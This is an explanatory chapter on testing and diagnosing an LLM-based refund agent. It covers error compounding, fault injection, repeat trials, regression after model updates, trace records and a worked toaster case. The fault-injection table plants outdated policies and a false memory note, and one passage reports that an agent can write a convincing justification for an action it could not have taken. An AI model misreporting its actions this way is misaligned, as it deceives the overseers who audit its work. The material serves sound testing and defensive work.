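Each safeguard described so far protects one part of the system, but a customer depends on the whole run. Suppose a refund takes ten steps, counting searches, lookups and decisions. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten succeed with a probability of

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or 60%. If the system also notices and repairs half of all step errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the probability rises to

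0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.78

or 78%. Without repairs, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time for nine runs in ten to succeed.

### When step errors share a cause

Steps in the same run are rarely independent. One outdated policy page can spoil the search, the deadline check and the refund amount together, so errors concentrate in fewer runs. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time for nine requests in ten, but only 59% of the time for the tenth, which depends on a badly scanned policy. The average is still 95%, but the chance that a randomly chosen run succeeds is

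0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.59¹⁰ ≈ 0.81

The overall result is better than 60%, but customers who need the badly scanned policy almost never get the right answer. Shared causes also make repairs less effective. For example, a system that checks a deadline by rereading the same outdated page will repeat the mistake.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on tasks in simulated business software, both singly and in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the single tasks. If tasks succeeded or failed independently, it would complete about 35% of chains of 20, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checked only the end of a chain and the earlier steps it depended on. The researchers also think models that complete the early tasks in a chain tend to complete the later ones, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

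The researchers set aside two groups of chains, which included many that no model could complete, and examined 219 failed runs of 20 tasks. In 169 of these runs, the agent did all the checked work correctly but returned a wrong or incomplete final answer. Of those 169 runs, 167 came from two of the nine simulated environments.

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can also give too high an estimate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an earlier error may not be visible in the record the agent works from. The agent may be 95% sure of a refund amount it calculated correctly from the wrong deadline. The paper adds that direct measurements in deployed agents are scarce, so a retailer has to measure its own complete runs.

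### A test procedure

The team should first test each component alone. It can measure the retriever's recall at k and call the order tool with invented orders. To test the agent's choices, *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends checking the trace for the right tool and arguments instead of judging the wording of the reply. The same check works in any language, since a complaint about order 4471 should lead to the same lookup in German as in English.

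Next, the team can run the whole system under three conditions: without documents, with the passages it retrieves, and with passages an employee picked by hand. If it answers 40, 150 and 180 of 200 questions correctly, better retrieval could add about 30 correct answers, but 20 errors would remain even with good evidence. The team should also count the questions that the system answers correctly without documents but incorrectly with retrieved passages, because the totals don't show them.

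The third stage is fault injection, in which the team plants a fault and observes what happens. The team should plant one fault at a time so that it knows what caused any change in the result. The table gives one example for each interface of the support agent.

| Interface | Planted fault | Safe result |
|---|---|---|
| Document to index | A refund table loses its column headings | The indexing program rejects the page |
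| Index to context | An expired policy replaces the current one | The date filter removes it, and the agent passes the case to an employee |
| Context to model | The exception for ex-display items is missing | The agent searches again or asks an employee |
| Model to tool | The order number belongs to another customer | The order system refuses the request |
| Tool to context | The lookup reports success but the delivery date is blank | The agent reports a failed lookup and pays nothing |
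| Session to memory | A false note says "history of refund misuse" | The note has no effect on the claim |

For each planted fault, the team should record whether the system detected it, whether the system recovered and whether the customer would have received a wrong result. Sinha and colleagues also propose measuring the position of the first error in a run and the share of runs that recover after a check catches an error. Both are easier to calculate in these tests than in production, where nobody knows for certain which error came first. The team also needs runs without a planted fault, because an agent sometimes fails without one.

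### How many test runs are enough

An agent can pass a test once and fail it on the next attempt. Wan and colleagues ran 467 tasks five times with each model. The share of tasks completed at least once varied little across models, from 85.4% to 92.3%, but the share completed all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. The stricter measure suits refunds, because the retailer needs each one to be right the first time.

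No failures in 300 independent trials still leaves a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, by the same calculation as for MemStrata (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For a retailer that issues 10,000 refunds a month, that could mean 100 wrong refunds a month. A single failure in the 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Running 30 cases ten times each doesn't provide 300 independent trials. If the agent behaves the same way every time, the team has only 30 separate results and an upper bound of about 9.5%. Wan and colleagues faced the same problem with tasks that none of their 19 models had solved. If the models were independent, a given model could still have up to a 14.6% chance of solving such a task at least once in five attempts. But the 19 models came from only about seven independent training efforts, and counting those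 instead raises the limit to 34.8%.

### Repeating the tests after a change

The retailer should add its most important tasks and past failures to its permanent test set for policy changes, as *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends. Because each test result applies to only one combination of model, prompt, documents and tools, the retailer should rerun the set after any change to the model, a prompt or a tool. It should compare the facts, refusals and actions in the new results with those in earlier ones, since two correct replies can use different words.

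*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) documents problems that can follow a model update. The researchers gave the same programming tasks to several versions of Claude. Sonnet 4.5 returned premature errors on tasks that required JSON, a standard format for structured data, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of data. If the retailer's refund program expects the amount in a fixed place, the program could reject a correct request because of an extra layer.

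In the same study, a database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The researchers suspect the provider made an unannounced change, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain it. They describe their study as small and manual, so it shows that such regressions happen but not how often.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns industrial control, recommends fixing the exact model version and logging its identifier with every decision to limit surprises from model updates. According to the tutorial, an update is more likely to break the output format than to worsen the model's reasoning, and a broken format is easier to detect automatically.

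An update can raise a system's average accuracy while breaking answers that used to be right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found such regressions, and found that no single signal, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which answers would break. Suppose an update corrects 12 of the retailer's 200 test cases and breaks six. The score rises by three percentage points, but all six broken cases may concern ex-display goods. *CASPER* (2026) looks for regressions in groups of related cases, because group results are more informative than the average and less erratic than single results.

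Failures from production belong in the test set too, but they are difficult to reproduce. *Chronicle* (2026) gives three reasons: a model's output can vary even at its most predictable setting, the data behind the tools changes, and retries alter the number of steps. Chronicle records the responses from a failed run and replays them, while new code runs at points the developer chooses. Full replay reproduced each of six recorded failures identically 20 times without calling a model. It can't show how a new model would behave, because the model's answers come from the recording. To test a new model, the team has to run it live and replay only the tool responses.

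### Finding the hop where a planted fault entered

In a multi-step run, a wrong answer may appear several steps after its cause. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, measured how well automatic methods can find the original error. In their benchmark, AgenticRAG-FP, agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini answered questions that require several searches. They changed one fact in the text retrieved at a chosen step, so they knew the right diagnosis, and then let the agent continue with new searches.

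Whenever the final answer was wrong, four methods tried to identify the hop:

- **Evidence coverage** searches each hop's passages for words from the correct answer and selects the earliest hop with too few.
- **A model judge** receives the full trace and names the earliest hop where the agent went wrong.
- **Single-hop repair** repeats one search on clean documents, leaves the later hops unchanged and asks for a new answer. It tries the hops in order and selects the first one whose repair makes the answer correct.
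- **Regeneration** makes the same repair, but the agent then redoes all the later steps.

The table shows how often each method named the right hop.

| Method | Fault at hop 1 (91 failures) | Fault at hop 2 (51 failures) | Fault at hop 3 (35 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Model judge | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Single-hop repair | 0.88 | 0.59 | Not tested |
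| Regeneration | 0.92 | 0.14 | Not tested |

Evidence coverage gets a perfect score at hop 1 because it selects that hop almost regardless of where the fault is, since passages from early hops rarely contain the final answer. Regeneration probably fails at hop 2 because it starts by repairing hop 1. The agent then repeats the search at hop 2 and gets clean text, so the answer becomes correct and the method selects hop 1. Neither repair method could succeed at hop 3 because each could try only two hops.

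At hop 2, single-hop repair was right in 30 of 51 cases and the judge in 25. Both were right in 19 cases, only the repair in 11, only the judge in 6, and neither in 15. If the two methods were equally good, the 17 cases where only one was right would split at least this unevenly about 33% of the time, so the difference isn't statistically significant. The judge used about 4,000 tokens per correct diagnosis, compared with 5,750 for single-hop repair and over 29,000 for regeneration.

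All four methods received the reference answer. An employee who has already worked out the correct refund could supply that answer, but a program monitoring live conversations could not.

In one case, the methods traced the same failure to three different hops. The question asked for the president of a country that had set up a commission with Indonesia. At hop 2, the researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison". The agent searched further and then reported that it couldn't find the president's name. Evidence coverage and regeneration selected hop 1, the judge selected hop 3, and only single-hop repair found the fault at hop 2.

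Larger faults were no easier to locate. In a separate test, the researchers removed the retrieved passages, replaced them with irrelevant ones, or added false or outdated claims. For faults at hop 2, the judge and single-hop repair each located the fault in 25% of failures, no better than picking one of three hops at random. The experiments had no control runs without a planted fault, so some failures may have had other causes. Each hop's failures also came from a different mix of questions, so the table doesn't show how accuracy changes with depth for the same question.

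### Where errors arise without planted faults

Planted faults are artificial, so their mix says little about which errors are common. Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025), in *FAIR-RAG*, analysed 200 errors that their own agentic RAG system had made, drawn equally from four sets of questions. A language model sorted the errors by source, and human experts checked the results:

- **Retrieval (32.5%):** the system didn't find the necessary documents, most often because the corpus didn't contain them.
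- **Generation (31.0%):** the model had the right evidence but wrote a wrong answer.
- **Evidence assessment (24.5%):** the system drew a wrong conclusion from the documents or stopped searching too early.
- **Query logic (12.0%):** the system usually failed to break the question into useful searches.

The share of errors from each cause depended heavily on the type of question. Retrieval caused 47% of the errors on simple factual questions, while evidence assessment caused 28–32% of those on questions that needed several searches. The retailer can use these categories for its own agent, but not the percentages.

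Unlike in AgenticRAG-FP, nobody knew the true cause of each error, so the percentages depend on the judgement of the model and the experts. Each error also received only one label, even though an error can have two causes. For example, a wrong refund can occur because the search misses an exception and the model then fails to detect that something is missing.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined how such errors developed in 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents answering questions. In the typical run, the error entered 18% of the way through. In 68 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of them. A language model annotated the runs, and no one has yet compared its labels with human labels.

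They needed only a text search to find that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 failed runs of an agent team called Magentic-One. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The original labellers had attributed 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinating one.

### Measured results for automatic recovery

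A system can try to recover from failures during a run. Babu and Agrawal tested a self-healing orchestrator, a program around the model that detects a failure, estimates its cause, applies a matching remedy and checks the result. It tries again after a timeout, corrects the call after a malformed argument, and repeats the search after an outdated passage. The main experiment used 100 artificial tasks with simulated tools and planted faults.

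| Method | Tasks completed, all conditions | Tasks completed with one recovery attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 70.1% | Not applicable |
| Retry the failed step | 94.5% | 85.3% |
| Plan the whole task again | 93.8% | 88.2% |
| Self-healing | 98.8% | 94.0% |

The columns come from separate experiments with different fault rates, so only differences within a column are meaningful. In another test, removing the step that estimates the cause lowered success from 99.3% to 95.7%. Choosing a suitable remedy helped, but simple retries achieved most of the gain over no recovery.

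The researchers also planted wrong but plausible tool outputs, which produce no error message. Checking the result reduced the share of completed tasks with an undetected error from 13.2–17.6% to zero. However, the check used each task's own success criteria, which a deployed system usually lacks. When a live model ran 15 tasks twice, the check raised the number of successful runs only from 29 to 30.

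Agents can also recover without special software. In AgenticRAG-FP, they still answered correctly in 71% of runs after a fact was changed at hop 1, 70% at hop 2 and 27% at hop 3. Pothuru and colleagues changed only the agent's copy of the text, so a later search could still find the correct version. An error on a page in the retailer's index would still be there when the agent searched again.

In 34 of the 95 failed runs, the agent responded to a problem, but it never completely removed the error. Typically, it planned a new action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem. Wang and colleagues selected only failed runs, so their data don't measure how often agents recover successfully. They judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would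 have repeated it after being restored.

### What a trace has to record

An investigator needs enough information to see what each component received and what it passed on.

| Part of the run | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | Time; versions of the model, prompts, tools and index; the component that wrote the final answer | Whether the failure began with an update, and whether an agent wrote the answer at all |
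| Search | Query, filters, all candidates with their scores, and the final selection | Whether the search or the re-ranker lost a passage |
| Passage | Exact text, source, author and period of validity | Whether the evidence was outdated or planted |
| Model call | Full context, settings and output | Whether the model had the right evidence |
| Tool call | Arguments, idempotency key, original payload and the version given to the model | Whether the tool or the program around it changed a value |
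| Check or recovery | Rejections, retries, approvals and their reasons | Whether anyone noticed the problem and what happened next |
| Memory | Notes read and written, with their sources | Whether an old error influenced the run |

The trace has to contain the retrieved text itself, since a link may lead to a page that has changed. It also has to contain the tool's original response because, as Sinha and colleagues warn, an agent can write a convincing justification for an action that was technically impossible.

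Gaps in a trace may go unnoticed until someone needs the missing data. Pothuru and colleagues couldn't measure how much their planted facts had changed the agents' later searches because their records lacked the necessary details for each hop. They have since changed their software to save those details.

A complete trace of a refund also contains the customer's address, messages and order history. The retailer should restrict access to traces, leave out payment details and credentials, and delete traces after a fixed period. When a customer asks the retailer to erase a note from the agent's memory, the retailer also has to consider copies of that note in the traces.

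### Monitoring the system in use

Simple counts reveal some problems. The retailer can monitor empty searches, failed tool calls, retries, rejected refund requests, cases passed to employees and steps per run. It should compare these counts by model version and type of request, because a sharp rise for partner items may barely change the total. A drop can also be a warning. For example, if order lookups fall after an update, the agent may be paying refunds without checking orders.

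Silent failures don't appear in these counts, so employees also have to review a random sample of apparently successful runs. If 1% of the month's 10,000 refunds are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain three of them on average and miss them all about 5% of the time. Employees should work out the correct refund before they see the agent's answer, so that a well-written reply doesn't influence them. Complaints are a poor substitute for this review because a customer who receives too much money has little reason to complain.

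### Diagnosing one wrong refund

Suppose such a review finds a customer who bought an ex-display toaster for $40 and reported it cracked 12 days after delivery. The agent refunded the full $40, but the clearance terms allow only half the price for ex-display goods, so the correct refund was $20.

The employee starts with the payment and works backwards. The payment system made one refund, with one idempotency key, for the right order, which rules out a duplicate refund or a mixed-up order. The order lookup returned `condition: ex_display`, so the tool worked and the model had the information it needed to look for a special rule.

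The search record contains a single query, "refund toaster damaged in delivery". The rule promising a full refund ranked first. The exception for ex-display items was in a separate passage, which ranked ninth of 50 candidates after re-ranking, and only the top five reached the model. The trace also shows that the retailer had switched to a new model three days earlier.

The team now has two possible causes: the new model and the split between the rule and its exception. It replays the request 20 times for each combination, using the recorded order data and a refund tool that can't move money. The invented results show the number of wrong refunds in each set of 20 runs.

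| Policy passages | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and exception separate | 2 | 17 |
| Rule and exception together | 0 | 1 |

The traces show that the old model usually searched again for "ex-display" after reading the payload and the new one usually didn't, which explains the difference. The index had contained the flaw for months, but the old model's extra searches had mostly compensated for it. If the team had compared only the two models, it would have blamed the update and left the flaw in place.

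The retailer puts the rule and its exception in one passage. One error in 20 runs could still reflect a true error rate of about 22%, so this change isn't enough on its own. The retailer also changes the payment system to read the item's condition and limit refunds on ex-display goods to half the price, whatever the model retrieves or requests.

The team then searches the traces for other full refunds on ex-display goods, including those from before the update, because the old model occasionally made the same mistake. It corrects any memory notes that record a full refund as the normal rule. Finally, it adds the toaster case to the permanent test set in two versions, one with the exception in the context and one without it. In the second version, the agent passes if it searches again or asks an employee.
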